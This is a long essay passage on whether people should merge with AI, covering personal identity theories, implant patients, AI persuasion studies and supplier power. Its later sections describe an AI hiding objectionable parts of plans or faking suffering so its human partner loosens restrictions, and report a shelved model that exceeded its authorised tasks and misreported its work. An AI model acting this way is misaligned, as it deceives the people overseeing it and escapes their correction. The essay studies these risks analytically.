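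Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to answer some of the objections to their simpler reversal test. They imagine that a poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate, and almost everyone would agree to use it. Years later the poison clears and people's brains begin to recover, which will make them more intelligent than they were before the accident. Hardly anyone would add more poison to the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if we should welcome the higher intelligence then, we have a strong reason to use the therapy now, even though there has been no poisoning.

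If the therapy were instead an AI implant that supplied the club players' moves, they might gratefully accept it after the poison ruined their ability to calculate. When that ability returned, many would switch the implant off, because they had only wanted a substitute for playing. Removing it would take away an aid but leave a healthy brain, unlike poisoning the water. The double reversal test therefore doesn't support this kind of merger, though it does support an implant that strengthened the players' own thinking, which they would probably want to keep.

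Bostrom and Ord extend the story to a series of accidents, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than anyone today. They ask at what point anyone should have refused. Agar doesn't need to name one, because many steps can together do harm that no single step does, just as a hundred more guests would ruin a dinner party even though one more never does.

### Reasons to prefer the present

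A preference for the status quo isn't always a bias. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that defenders of the status quo can meet the test's burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose.

Attachment to the way we are is one possible reason not to merge. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which researchers gave students a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then offered to swap. About 90% kept what they had, though roughly half should have preferred the other gift. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which wouldn't be irrational. They set such feelings aside because they are judging the overall consequences for society, and fondness for the status quo is only one of many. Somebody deciding whether to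 merge is also asking what would be good for her. If she loves the slow, fallible way she plays chess, that love is part of the answer. It can't settle the matter for people who don't share it, and it gives her no reason to stop them from merging.

The burden of making a change can also be a good reason not to make it. For example, the United States might be better off with metric units and still be right not to switch. Bostrom and Ord reply that society would bear the burden of adopting cognitive enhancement once and benefit permanently. This is plausible for a gene therapy, but an AI implant would need updates, repairs and eventually another operation, so some of the burden would recur.

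Risk is the most serious of these reasons. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpected benefits. A tribe of Australopithecus, our small-brained ancestors, could not have foreseen poetry or humour if it had debated whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. Agar could answer that modern humans gained the poetry, and that the dispute is about whether the change would have been good for the tribe. He also warns that some changes are rationally irreversible. As McBain explains, a person whose values have changed may be unable to see that she made a mistake.

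Blackford takes this risk seriously, although he hopes people will eventually overcome many human limits. Someone who trains as a doctor will also change her values, but she can look at other doctors first, whereas nobody can yet look at a radically enhanced person. He therefore recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate steps, with a chance to take stock after each one. Agar would refuse the later steps, but the two could agree on the early ones.

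## The case that merging would end the person

Agar and Blackford assume that a person remains the same person after enhancement, but Susan Schneider doubts this. Schneider (2008) argues in *Future Minds* that if the people before and after are two different people, knowingly choosing enhancement would be tantamount to suicide. She can therefore accept everything Bostrom says about posthuman music and still advise people against enhancement.

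### Two ways to disappear

In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a shop in 2045 called the Center for Mind Design. Its Human Calculator product gives buyers a savant's mathematical ability, and Zen Garden gives them the meditative states of a Zen master. A bundle called Merge gradually moves all of a buyer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Turner and Schneider assume everything in the shop is medically safe and ask whether the buyer would survive.

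A buyer who merged with AI might stop having experiences. Tasting coffee feels like something, and nobody fully understands why the brain's information processing feels like anything. If microchips can't support experience, she would lose hers when they replaced the brain areas responsible for it. She might still talk, work and laugh at jokes, but she would be what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like a person and feels nothing. Intelligent behaviour wouldn't prove that she was still conscious. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes today's AI systems as arguably already intelligent in some ways, but treats whether they could ever be conscious as a separate question.

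Schneider proposes a chip test to find out. Surgeons would replace part of a patient's brain with a chip, and researchers would ask her whether anything had changed. If a chip in her visual areas made her report that colours had vanished, that kind of chip would have failed. If she reported no change, that would be weaker evidence. Engineers would design the chip to send the same signals as the neurons it replaced, including those that lead her to say she sees red, so a perfect chip would make her say so whether or not she saw anything.

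If chips can support experience after all, someone conscious would emerge from five years of Merge, but she might not be the buyer. Turner and Schneider think this is even harder to test, because she would have the buyer's memories and sincerely believe she was the buyer.

### What each theory of the person implies

Whether the buyer survives depends on what a person is, and philosophers disagree about that.

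On the soul theory, a person is an immaterial mind, so she survives as long as the enhanced body keeps the same soul. Schneider points out in *Future Minds* that the theory is not in itself an objection to enhancement, since a soul might well stay in a radically enhanced body, but nobody knows how to check whether it has.

According to the brain theory, a person is her brain and body, and her thinking can't move to another material. She dies if artificial parts replace too much of her brain. Schneider calls this "brain drain".

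According to the psychological continuity theory, a person survives if someone later inherits her memories, beliefs and character in the right way, whatever that later person is made of.

Other philosophers deny that there is a lasting self at all. David Hume found only bundles of impressions, and the Buddha taught something similar. On this view, nobody survives Merge, just as nobody survives from one week to the next in ordinary life. Someone who holds this view might still buy Merge to add intelligence to the universe, but not to save her own life. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, says that transhumanists, who want technology to carry people past their present limits, have not yet dealt with these doubts about the self.

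The other three theories give different answers for different degrees of coupling:

| Theory | Outside assistant | Implant beside an intact brain | Gradual replacement | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soul | She survives | She survives if her soul stays | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |
| Brain | She survives | She survives | She dies at some unknown point | She dies, or lives on beside a copy |
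| Psychological continuity | She survives | She survives unless it changes her too much | She survives if her memories and character carry over | She survives if they carry over to one successor only |

Which products are dangerous depends on the theory. Suppose Zen Garden is a small implant that destroys no tissue but makes an anxious, quarrelsome woman serene overnight. The implant would be safe on the brain theory but risky on the psychological one. Replacing her neurons one at a time with perfect substitutes, so that even her husband noticed no change, would be safe on the psychological theory but eventually fatal on the brain theory.

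If the brain theory is right, there must be a point at which replacement becomes fatal. In TNW's *Implanting AI chips in your mind could cause you to lose yourself* (2019), Schneider says a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact". She asks whether the limit would be 15% of the brain or 75%, and says any choice seems arbitrary. An arbitrary line doesn't prove there is no danger, because a gradual change can still do harm, as when extra guests ruin Agar's dinner party although no particular guest marks the point where it happens.

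In Psyche's *What removing large chunks of brain taught me about selfhood*, a neurosurgeon describes removing whole lobes from patients, who sometimes had subtle changes in memory or personality but still felt whole. The surgeon has also removed half the brain in young children with epilepsy, and nobody thinks they became different children. But these patients kept living brain tissue that went on doing the thinking, and merging would leave none.

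Kurzweil raises a harder objection to the brain theory. Neurons last a long time, but he says they replace all their molecules within a month. If a person were just a collection of matter, she would have died many times before adulthood. A defender of the theory has to say that the brain survives because new molecules join a living organ that keeps working, and then explain why carbon molecules can join it but silicon parts can't. One possible answer is that only living cells can produce experience, but that returns to the unsettled question about consciousness.

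On one version of the psychological theory, even an AI assistant outside the body could threaten a person's identity. Turner and Schneider discuss philosophers such as Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd, who hold that identity requires more than memories, and that a person must also connect her life into a story. A lifelog, such as a camera worn around the neck that photographs the day, can help someone with Alzheimer's disease remember her past. But if software picks the photographs and arranges them into a story, she is no longer its only author. Turner and Schneider leave open whether this weakens her identity, since she may need only to have the story, not to have composed it. If composing it does matter, a person could lose something of herself without surgery, by letting an AI interpret her life for her.

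### Patterns, copies and the jewel

Most people who hope to upload themselves hold a version of the psychological theory that Kurzweil calls patternism. He compares a person to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts for years while the water changes constantly. On this view, a person's pattern is the algorithm her brain runs, including her memories and her ways of perceiving and reasoning, so if a computer ran the same algorithm, she would be in the computer.

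In the extract from her book *Artificial You* that Nautilus published, Schneider draws her main objection from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has a brain tumour that could kill him at any moment, so he pays a company to scan his brain and transfer him to an android body. The scan works, and the android begins its new life. But Jake is still in the scanner with his tumour, and the company sends him to the moon for the rest of his life.

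Both the android and the man on the moon have Jake's pattern. If having that pattern were enough to be Jake, both would be Jake, and so they would be the same person. They aren't, since one could die while the other lives. Schneider concludes that the pattern can't be enough. A patternist could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, as Jake does when he walks from the scanner to the spaceship, but then the android was never Jake, and no one would survive by uploading.

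The same problem arises within a single body in a story by the science fiction writer Greg Egan (1995). Schneider used the story in a newspaper article, which Goyal (2019) describes in *Merging AI With Human Brain Could Be Suicidal, Says Scientist*. Doctors put a device called the jewel into a newborn's brain, where it monitors the brain and learns to imitate it. By adulthood, the jewel can think and behave exactly as the person does. Surgeons then remove the person's brain and let the jewel take over.

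Until the operation, she has a working brain with a perfect imitation, the jewel, next to it. Schneider finds it implausible that her consciousness would move to the jewel when the surgeons destroy her brain. It's more likely that the operation kills her and leaves the jewel controlling her body. Her family would notice no difference, because the jewel would behave as she did and say that the operation had succeeded.

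This argument is strong against copying someone and then destroying the original, but much weaker against gradual replacement. If surgeons replaced one neuron at a time, with each new part taking over as the old one stopped, there would never be two complete minds, and the person would follow an unbroken path through space and time. Schneider needs the brain theory to show that this would kill her. She can't show it with the jewel example alone, because that example depends on the healthy brain beside the jewel.

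Patternists can also reply that keeping the same pattern is enough for survival only when the pattern doesn't branch, so Jake would have survived if the scanner had destroyed his body. That makes his survival depend on what happens to somebody else, which is strange, though some philosophers accept it. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) argues that uploading raises no harder problems about identity than the body-swapping cases philosophers have long discussed.

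Turner and Schneider also argue, less convincingly, that a person can't be a program. They say a program is an abstract thing, like an equation, that doesn't exist in space or time, whereas a mind exists in time and makes things happen. But a patternist can reply that a person is the running of a program on some machine, and that this process also exists in time and makes things happen.

### Growing up

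Bostrom agrees that some changes would end a person. If Mr Bloggs turned into the composer Joseph Haydn, he would have to lose his memories, his goals and his whole personality, and it isn't clear that any of him would be left to enjoy writing symphonies. Becoming posthuman needn't be like that. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest under seven conditions:

1. The changes add new capacities or improve old ones without sacrificing any.
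2. They happen gradually, over a long period.
3. The person chooses each step freely and competently.
4. She can still use her old capacities from time to time.
5. She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions.
6. She keeps many of her relationships.
7. The change fits her life story and her idea of herself.

He adds that she might survive in every way that matters even if some of these failed. He says we shouldn't hold technology to a stricter standard than we apply to emigration, a change of career or a religious conversion.

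The seven conditions would rule out many enhancements. Zen Garden fails the second if it works overnight, and the fifth if serenity removes most of what she used to care about. The club player's chess implant meets the fourth only if she can switch it off. But none of the conditions concerns what the person is made of. If surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one by one over 30 years, with her consent and without changing her character, she could meet all seven, yet on the brain theory she would be dead. The conditions are a good guide for someone who already accepts a psychological theory, but they give a believer in the brain theory no reason to abandon it.

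Bostrom compares becoming posthuman with growing up, and means the comparison to hold under any theory of personal identity. An adult has vastly greater mental powers than she had as a baby, and different emotions. If our standard for identity is loose, the baby survived this change, and people could survive becoming posthuman too. If it is strict, the baby didn't survive, but nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune, so losing identity in that sense needn't be one either.

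Bostrom uses the same reasoning against Walter Glannon, who argued that a life of 200 years would be undesirable because memories and plans couldn't hold one person together for so long. Bostrom answers that some projects would take centuries, and that adults can't remember infancy either. He also imagines a prisoner with one day to live who is pardoned and can expect another 40 years. The pardon multiplies the prisoner's life expectancy by 14,610 without making him somebody else. This is persuasive about long life, which needn't change the brain except to keep it healthy.

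The comparison with growing up doesn't show that a person would survive merging with AI. Under the brain theory, a person can survive changes in memory and character, but not the loss of the living brain. The baby survives growing up because the same living brain develops throughout, while the buyer of Merge doesn't survive. Someone who holds this theory can therefore consistently accept that growing up is harmless and still refuse Merge.

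Growing up also fits Bostrom's own conditions poorly, because no baby chooses to become an adult and hardly anyone keeps memories from infancy. He could reply that this only shows how little survival requires. But a baby has very little to lose, because she has no marriage, no half-written book and no opinions about what sort of person she wants to be. A woman of 45 who has all of these might lose far more in a change as large as the one from baby to adult.

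The comparison does answer the claim that a great increase in ability must in itself end a person, because every adult has already been through one. It gives much stronger support to an implant that helps an intact brain learn over many years than to a transfer to the cloud.

### Whether survival is what matters

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people worry too much about whether a future person will be them. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, applies this argument to merging, beginning with a patient about to have half her brain replaced by silicon circuits. She wants to know whether she will be the one who wakes up. Parfit didn't believe that people have anything like an indivisible soul, and he thought that without one, her question need not have a yes-or-no answer, though it seems to.

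Parfit compared persons to nations. Historians can describe everything that changed or stayed the same in England in 1066. If someone asks whether it was still the same nation, there is no further fact to discover, only a decision about how to use the words. He thought that once we know how much of the patient's memory, character and brain will carry over, we know everything about her survival.

Parfit next considers branching. Suppose that a computer receives all of someone's psychological states, and that this would be as good for her as ordinary survival. Then suppose a second computer receives them too. The two uploads can't both be her, since they aren't each other, and neither has a better claim to be her, so it seems that she no longer exists. But the second computer has taken nothing away from the first. Parfit asks, "how can a double success be a failure?" If it can't, then she had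 reason to want somebody to continue her memories and plans, and it doesn't matter whether that somebody is her.

Some philosophers, including Ernest Sosa, resist this. Sosa says that a person who loves cubes, and learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces, should start to value six-sidedness rather than stop valuing cubes. In the same way, someone who learns that survival is just unbranched continuity should value unbranched continuity. Weir replies with the example of a person who treasures amethyst because she thinks it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, she can reasonably value it less. Weir's example fits better if people value their survival because they think it is something deeper than continuity. Many probably do, but it's hard to be sure that they would have no other reason to care about it.

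David Lewis suggested that when someone branches, two people had shared one body all along, and both survive the split. Parfit objected that if somebody then destroyed the second computer, one of the two people would be gone, although the first computer would still run a mind continuous with hers. Lewis conceded that in such a case she could reasonably want only the continuity.

If Parfit is right, Schneider can't say that at some percentage of replacement the buyer suddenly loses everything that mattered, and advocates of merging can't promise that she will live forever in the sense she probably has in mind. Weir, who would rather live on through children and philosophy articles, thinks this leaves the advocates in a dilemma. He argues that they want to become posthuman because they care deeply about their own future, which makes sense only if identity is a deep fact, but they believe it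 is possible because they think identity is just a pattern.

On Parfit's view, a careful buyer should ask how much of her memory, character and plans will last, and should care less about the future person as these fade. Weir infers that she would prefer changes that keep her psychological links to that person strong, and so leave human nature mostly as it is. But these links also fade in an ordinary life, and a 20-year-old may have less in common with herself at 80 than with an upload made tomorrow.

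The Nation (2026) warns that uploaded minds could share memories and personality traits until the boundaries between individuals dissolved. It would then be hard to say, on a psychological theory of identity, how many people there were. Parfit would say there was no further fact to find, but someone who loved one of them might think something had been lost.

### What people with implants report

Rita Leggett, who had epilepsy, volunteered for a trial of an experimental device, made by NeuroVista, that monitored her brain for signs of a seizure. According to the Australian research centre ACES (2021), surgeons removed it three years later, after the company ran out of money. The philosopher Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues interviewed one patient over six years for *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023). She felt more able to act and more continuous as a person with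 the implant, and reported lasting trauma after its removal. According to the paper, she lost capacities she had gained from the device, and hers was the first reported case of its kind.

Her experience runs against what Schneider's argument might suggest. The patient felt that joining with the machine had made her more herself, and being separated from it harmed her. Clark and Chalmers suggested that losing Otto's notebook would be something like a brain injury, and her case is the closest thing to evidence for that. But it is one patient's account, and a device that eases the fear of seizures could also make someone feel more herself without becoming part of her, as reliable crutches might.

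Other patients notice much less. Medical Xpress' *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients' sense of self or personality* (2021) reports research on a closed-loop implant that doctors already use to treat epilepsy. The device reads the brain's activity and responds by stimulating it. Patients' personalities and views of themselves didn't change, although the device gave them new insights into their illness. This is reassuring about implants that leave a brain intact and do one narrow job. But an implant that supplied ideas or altered what its owner wanted might affect her sense of self differently.

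We also can't use such reports to determine which theory of identity is true. A patient who says she feels like a new woman doesn't mean that her old self has died. If surgeons had replaced her with a perfect copy, the copy would say that she felt fine. The narrator of Egan's story sees this problem at 14. When asked whether he is the jewel or the human, he has to answer "the human", because only the brain controls his mouth. But the jewel, which imitates the brain perfectly, would have meant to give the same answer.

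### Deciding without an answer

Schneider recommends what she calls metaphysical humility. Philosophers have argued about personal identity for centuries, so nobody should risk her life on one theory just because a company finds it convenient. Turner and Schneider want a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration to make sellers of brain enhancements disclose this dispute, as drug companies disclose side effects. They compare this with the counselling that many hospitals require before a genetic test. They also advise people not to replace healthy brain tissue. AI parts could work alongside it, and biological treatments could keep it working longer.

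This advice is sensible for someone who wants sharper thinking, but it is harder to follow for someone who wants to keep up with AI, because Chalmers expects that doing so would eventually mean giving up the biological brain. If he is right, the mergers that are safest for a person's identity would protect her least against a faster rival.

Humility about identity doesn't always favour refusing, either. Suppose a woman expects 40 more years of ordinary life, and let *p* be the probability that Merge would end her. If surviving it would give her a life worth *V* ordinary years, she does better on average by accepting when (1 − *p*) × *V* is greater than 40. If Merge would make her next 40 years a quarter better, *V* is 50, and she should refuse if *p* is above 20%. If it would give her 400 good years, she should accept unless *p* is above 90%. The calculation assumes that ten times as many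 years are ten times as good, which she may not believe, and nobody can tell her what *p* is. But it shows that two people with the same doubts about identity could reasonably choose differently if they expect different benefits.

Schneider seems to agree. When the journalist John Horgan asked her about enhancement in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she said she would stick to slow, biological changes, but might take a chance on some chips if she had a brain tumour and a month to live. She still wouldn't count on uploading, because she is convinced it would only make a double.

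## The case that others would direct the merged mind

Even if a person survived a merger with her memories and consciousness intact, she might no longer control her own life. The AI joined to her might pursue aims that weren't hers. The company that supplied it might use its power over her. Or her own values might shift gradually until she freely chose things she would once have refused.

### Why an AI might work around its partner

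According to niplav, an AI whose aims differed from its human partner's would have a reason to remove her from the partnership. Suppose the AI is a maximiser, a system that tries to achieve some goal as fully as possible. As long as she can change its plans, it will sometimes achieve less than it could have. Stopping her from interfering would therefore help, whatever the goal was and even if the AI bore her no ill will. Researchers call this a convergent instrumental strategy, meaning a step that is useful for almost any purpose, as earning money is for people with very different plans.

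Suppose the AI's plan scores *A* by the AI's own measure, the plan its human partner would substitute scores *B*, and she steps in with probability *p*. Removing her influence then gains the AI *p*(*A* − *B*) on average. With invented scores of 100 and 40 and a 30% chance that she steps in, the gain is 18 points. The AI would therefore benefit from any method of removing her veto that lost it fewer than 18 points, counting the risk that somebody would notice and switch it off. If the AI shared her goal, she would step in mainly to correct its mistakes, so *B* would be higher than *A* and the AI would do better by leaving her in charge.

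The AI could make her veto ineffective without hurting her or taking the veto away. It could make sure she never used it, for instance by describing a plan without the part she would object to.

This argument assumes that the AI is a maximiser. Nobody has shown that today's systems maximise anything, and niplav treats AI this way partly because the mathematics of other kinds of agent is still unsatisfactory. A weaker form of the worry doesn't need this assumption, because an agent that isn't a maximiser might still pursue its task so persistently that it treats its user's limits as obstacles.

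OpenAI found behaviour of this kind in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

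The model in these tests seems to have pursued its users' tasks too hard, but the tests don't show that it had aims opposed to theirs. OpenAI noticed the problem before the public could use the model. The tests also didn't involve anyone's brain, but inaccurate reports would matter more in a merger than they do on a screen. A programmer who doubts an agent's account of its work can read the log. Otto has no memory to check his notebook against, and a merged person who relied on an AI in the same way would misremember her own actions if the AI's reports were wrong.

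### Reading from the brain and writing to it

How easily an AI could work around its human partner depends partly on whether the device connecting them only reads from her brain or also writes to it. niplav describes a possible merger in which the AI shows a person various outcomes, signals from her brain indicate how much she likes each one, and the AI looks for ways to bring about those she rates highest. With a device that only reads, the AI has to find outcomes she likes, or at least make them look attractive. If the device also writes, the AI could instead stimulate the cells that signal liking, and she would sincerely approve of a plan she would otherwise have hated.

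Restricting the device to a few signals in one small region might not be enough. niplav points out that the brain isn't built from sealed compartments. People also have a long evolutionary history of dealing with manipulation through speech, but none with manipulation of their neurons. The more restricted the device, the less useful it would be. No AI with goals of its own controls the writing devices that patients have now.

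An obvious reply is to build devices that only read from the brain. This would remove the most direct danger, and little might be lost if Bostrom is right that the eyes already carry information into the brain well enough. Reading might also give the person more control, because a fast link could help her catch a bad plan early. niplav also suggests letting people do the long-term planning, where misaligned aims might be most likely to appear, and leaving only the short-term steps to the AI.

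Even a read-only device would teach the AI about its human partner's psychology faster than conversation could, and the AI could still influence her through what it displayed. niplav imagines a person who inspects an AI's inner workings with special software. If the AI understood both her and the software, it could alter itself so that the display seemed to show it suffering from its confinement. She might then loosen the restrictions out of pity, even though the device had sent no signals into her brain.

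### What an AI can do with words

There is now good evidence on how far an AI can persuade people through text alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The work first appeared in June 2026 and comes mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

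In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the number of points by which each group of humans moved opinion, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it:

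| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back to practise against the AI that had beaten them and to see what it would have said in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an improvement that could have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points in that experiment. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

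The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers had told it to argue mainly by giving information, the approach that had worked best in earlier experiments with 19 models and more than 76,000 participants, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*. In the new study, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, and accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false.

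Many advocates of merging want a faster link between people and AI. If people are easier to persuade when claims arrive faster than they can weigh them, a faster link could make them even easier to persuade. Nobody has tested this, and the link might make no difference, because the brain can extract meaning only so quickly.

Researchers told the AI what to argue for, so the study measures how persuasive an AI can be, not whether it would try to persuade people on its own. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. But a merged person would be in contact with the same AI every day for years, and the researchers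 leave open whether the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate.

Defenders of merging can reply that people already let others shape what they believe and do. Hardly anyone checks a doctor's pharmacology or a pilot's route, and most passengers are safer leaving the flying to the pilot. Deferring to a well-informed AI could be just as sensible. But trust in doctors works partly because licensing boards, courts and second opinions provide outside checks. A patient can also stop trusting her doctor, since she doesn't depend on him for the judgement she uses to assess him. A merged person might have to use her AI to assess the AI itself. This reply therefore supports merging only if she can still check the AI without relying on it, for example by asking a friend who hasn't merged or using a rival company's system.

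### The company behind the AI

An AI with no aims of its own could still serve someone else's aims. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a dispute have equally good AI, power may pass to whoever builds it, because the builders decide which positions their models will argue for. The supplier of a merged person's AI would have this kind of influence over her private thinking. For example, the supplier could affect which considerations came to mind when she was wondering whether to change jobs.

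The AI's developer could direct the merged mind without meaning to, through an update. AI systems can behave quite differently from one version to the next. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would exceed their permissions. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when tested without the safeguards used in the released product, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, was worse than its predecessor at staying within scope. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report as saying that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

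When a company updates one of these models, someone who uses it on a screen can complain about the new version and double-check its work for a while, but a merged person would find that part of her own thinking had changed overnight. The company would have tested the update on thousands of standard tasks, but not on how it fitted with the rest of her thinking.

The supplier would also set the price. the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes a mode that produces text up to 4.5 times faster than normal. Subscribers who pay $200 a month can use it with the cheaper model, Sol, but only those who pay $500 can use it with Astra. For a programmer, this is an ordinary choice between products, but if the model did much of her thinking, losing her job and dropping to the cheaper plan would make her think more slowly just when she needed to find another.

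If she stopped paying, or the company closed, she could lose the AI entirely. The epilepsy patient whom Gilbert interviewed found it traumatic to lose an implant that only warned of seizures. Nobody had threatened that patient with its removal, but a company that could take away part of a customer's mind would have great power over her even without threatening her, because she would have a strong reason to accept its new terms.

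The supplier would hold her data too. An implant has to pick up signals from her brain to work, so unless the device processed them all itself, the company could learn how she reacted to an idea before she said anything about it. Those reactions would be valuable to anyone who wanted to persuade her, whatever the law on brain data allowed. Others might also gain access. In the discussion with mishka, Helm-Burger warns that criminals or a hostile government who captured a human-AI team could retrain the AI and brainwash or torture the human.

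She could avoid many of these problems by owning the AI and running it on her own hardware. But she would then have to maintain and secure it herself, and she might miss out on a large company's testing. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was a responsible use of a company's power to decide which version its customers get.

### Gandhi's pills

A person's values could also drift without interference from an AI or a company. Value drift is a change in what someone cares about that she would not have approved of beforehand. A donor's values would drift if an implant made her stop caring about the poor. If she switched charities after learning that hers wastes its money, her values would not have drifted, because she always wanted her money to do good.

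A thought experiment about Gandhi shows how a person's values could drift through a series of free choices. Gandhi would refuse any sum of money to take a pill that made him willing to kill, because he cares now about the people he might kill later. But he might accept a pill that only slightly weakened his objection to violence if it came with enough money to feed a starving village. The next day he would object to violence a little less, so he would be a little more willing to take another pill.

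Suppose there are five pills, and each removes a fifth of Gandhi's original concern about violence. The money is worth 4 to him every time. A slight loss of concern rarely leads to harm but a total loss often does, so let the total expected harm be the square of the number of pills he has taken, which gives 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. At each step, he weighs the added harm by whatever concern he has left:

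| Pill | Concern left before taking it | Added harm, as the original Gandhi weighs it | Added harm, as he weighs it now | Value of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 80% | 3 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 60% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 40% | 7 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 20% | 9 | 1.8 | 4 |

Gandhi takes all five pills because the money always outweighs the harm as he sees it at the time. The original Gandhi would have stopped after the second pill and refused the full set, which by his standards brings benefits of 20 and harm of 25. But by the time he is offered the third pill, he has lost two-fifths of his original concern.

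The slide isn't inevitable. If the money were worth only 2, Gandhi would take the first pill and refuse the second. If he could foresee the whole sequence, he might also protect himself by asking a friend to destroy the last three pills. If he couldn't arrange something like that, he would do better to refuse the first pill.

Helm-Burger applies the example to uploaded people who have to compete for work. One of them might edit her mind to make herself keener on her job. Each edit would make her care less about her friends, her garden and everything else, so she would have less to lose by making the next one. He also fears that people who were free to edit themselves might stimulate their own feelings of reward until they lost interest in the world. No implant yet lets a healthy worker adjust her ambition, but one that could write to the brain precisely enough might offer the same temptations.

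### Whether drift is anything new

Robin Hanson, the economist whose theory of intelligence Buterin cites, answers such worries by arguing that human values have always changed dramatically. In his view, they changed mainly through competition, chance, and economic and technological change, rather than because people reasoned their way to better ones, and nobody was asked for consent. Even without AI, he expects our descendants to have values very different from ours. So when people fear the values of future AIs much more than those of future humans, he accuses them of "othering" the AIs, or treating them as a hostile out-group.

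The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this seriously but doesn't think it shows that drift is harmless. He argues that if our descendants' values would horrify us even after we had understood and thought about them, we have a reason to influence them. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't stop us from becoming so unlike them. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone would be glad of whatever process produced their own values, so even beings who wanted to create as much suffering as possible would be glad that we hadn't stopped them.

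He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad after reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but if we could explain to him why it was wrong and he came to agree, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. A merged person's changes could pass the same test, though Gandhi fails it after the third pill. If she became less interested in money and could explain why in terms her old self would have accepted, the change would be moral progress rather than drift.

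Carlsmith feels uneasy about controlling what future people will value and doesn't want to fix today's values in place, but he makes a distinction that weakens Hanson's comparison for merging. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone who diverts it to a button that creates Bill instead hasn't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Much of the historical change Hanson describes happened similarly, as new generations replaced old ones. A merged person already exists and has values, so changing those values without her approval is much closer to brainwashing.

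People's values also change over a lifetime, often without their consent. Parenthood, for example, changes most people in some ways they didn't agree to beforehand. But those influences come from many sources, and no single company can adjust them all at once.

### Breaks and outside checks

If the danger is gradual change, periodic breaks from the AI might help. mishka, who usually has non-invasive devices in mind, thinks it reasonable to insist that people be able to disconnect, take a long break, and reconnect, repeatedly. During a break, a person could review her recent decisions without the AI's help and ask her friends whether she had changed.

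An option to disconnect would help only if the person wanted to use it. After three pills, Gandhi sees little reason to take an antidote. A schedule of breaks that the person agreed to before merging would work better, particularly if someone else enforced it. Even then, disconnecting wouldn't undo whatever the AI had already changed in the person's brain, and someone who had come to depend on the AI might be unable to judge anything without it. mishka accepts that much would remain uncertain even with regular breaks.

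Helm-Burger would restrict merged teams much as he would restrict AI. He wouldn't let them build new AI systems, modify themselves or gather resources, and he would trust their scientific results only as far as people without AI enhancement could verify them. He thinks such a team could still do useful research. But he treats the person in it as a possible danger to others, and few people who hope to merge for a freer and larger life would want to live under his rules.

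### What would remain if the AI were aligned

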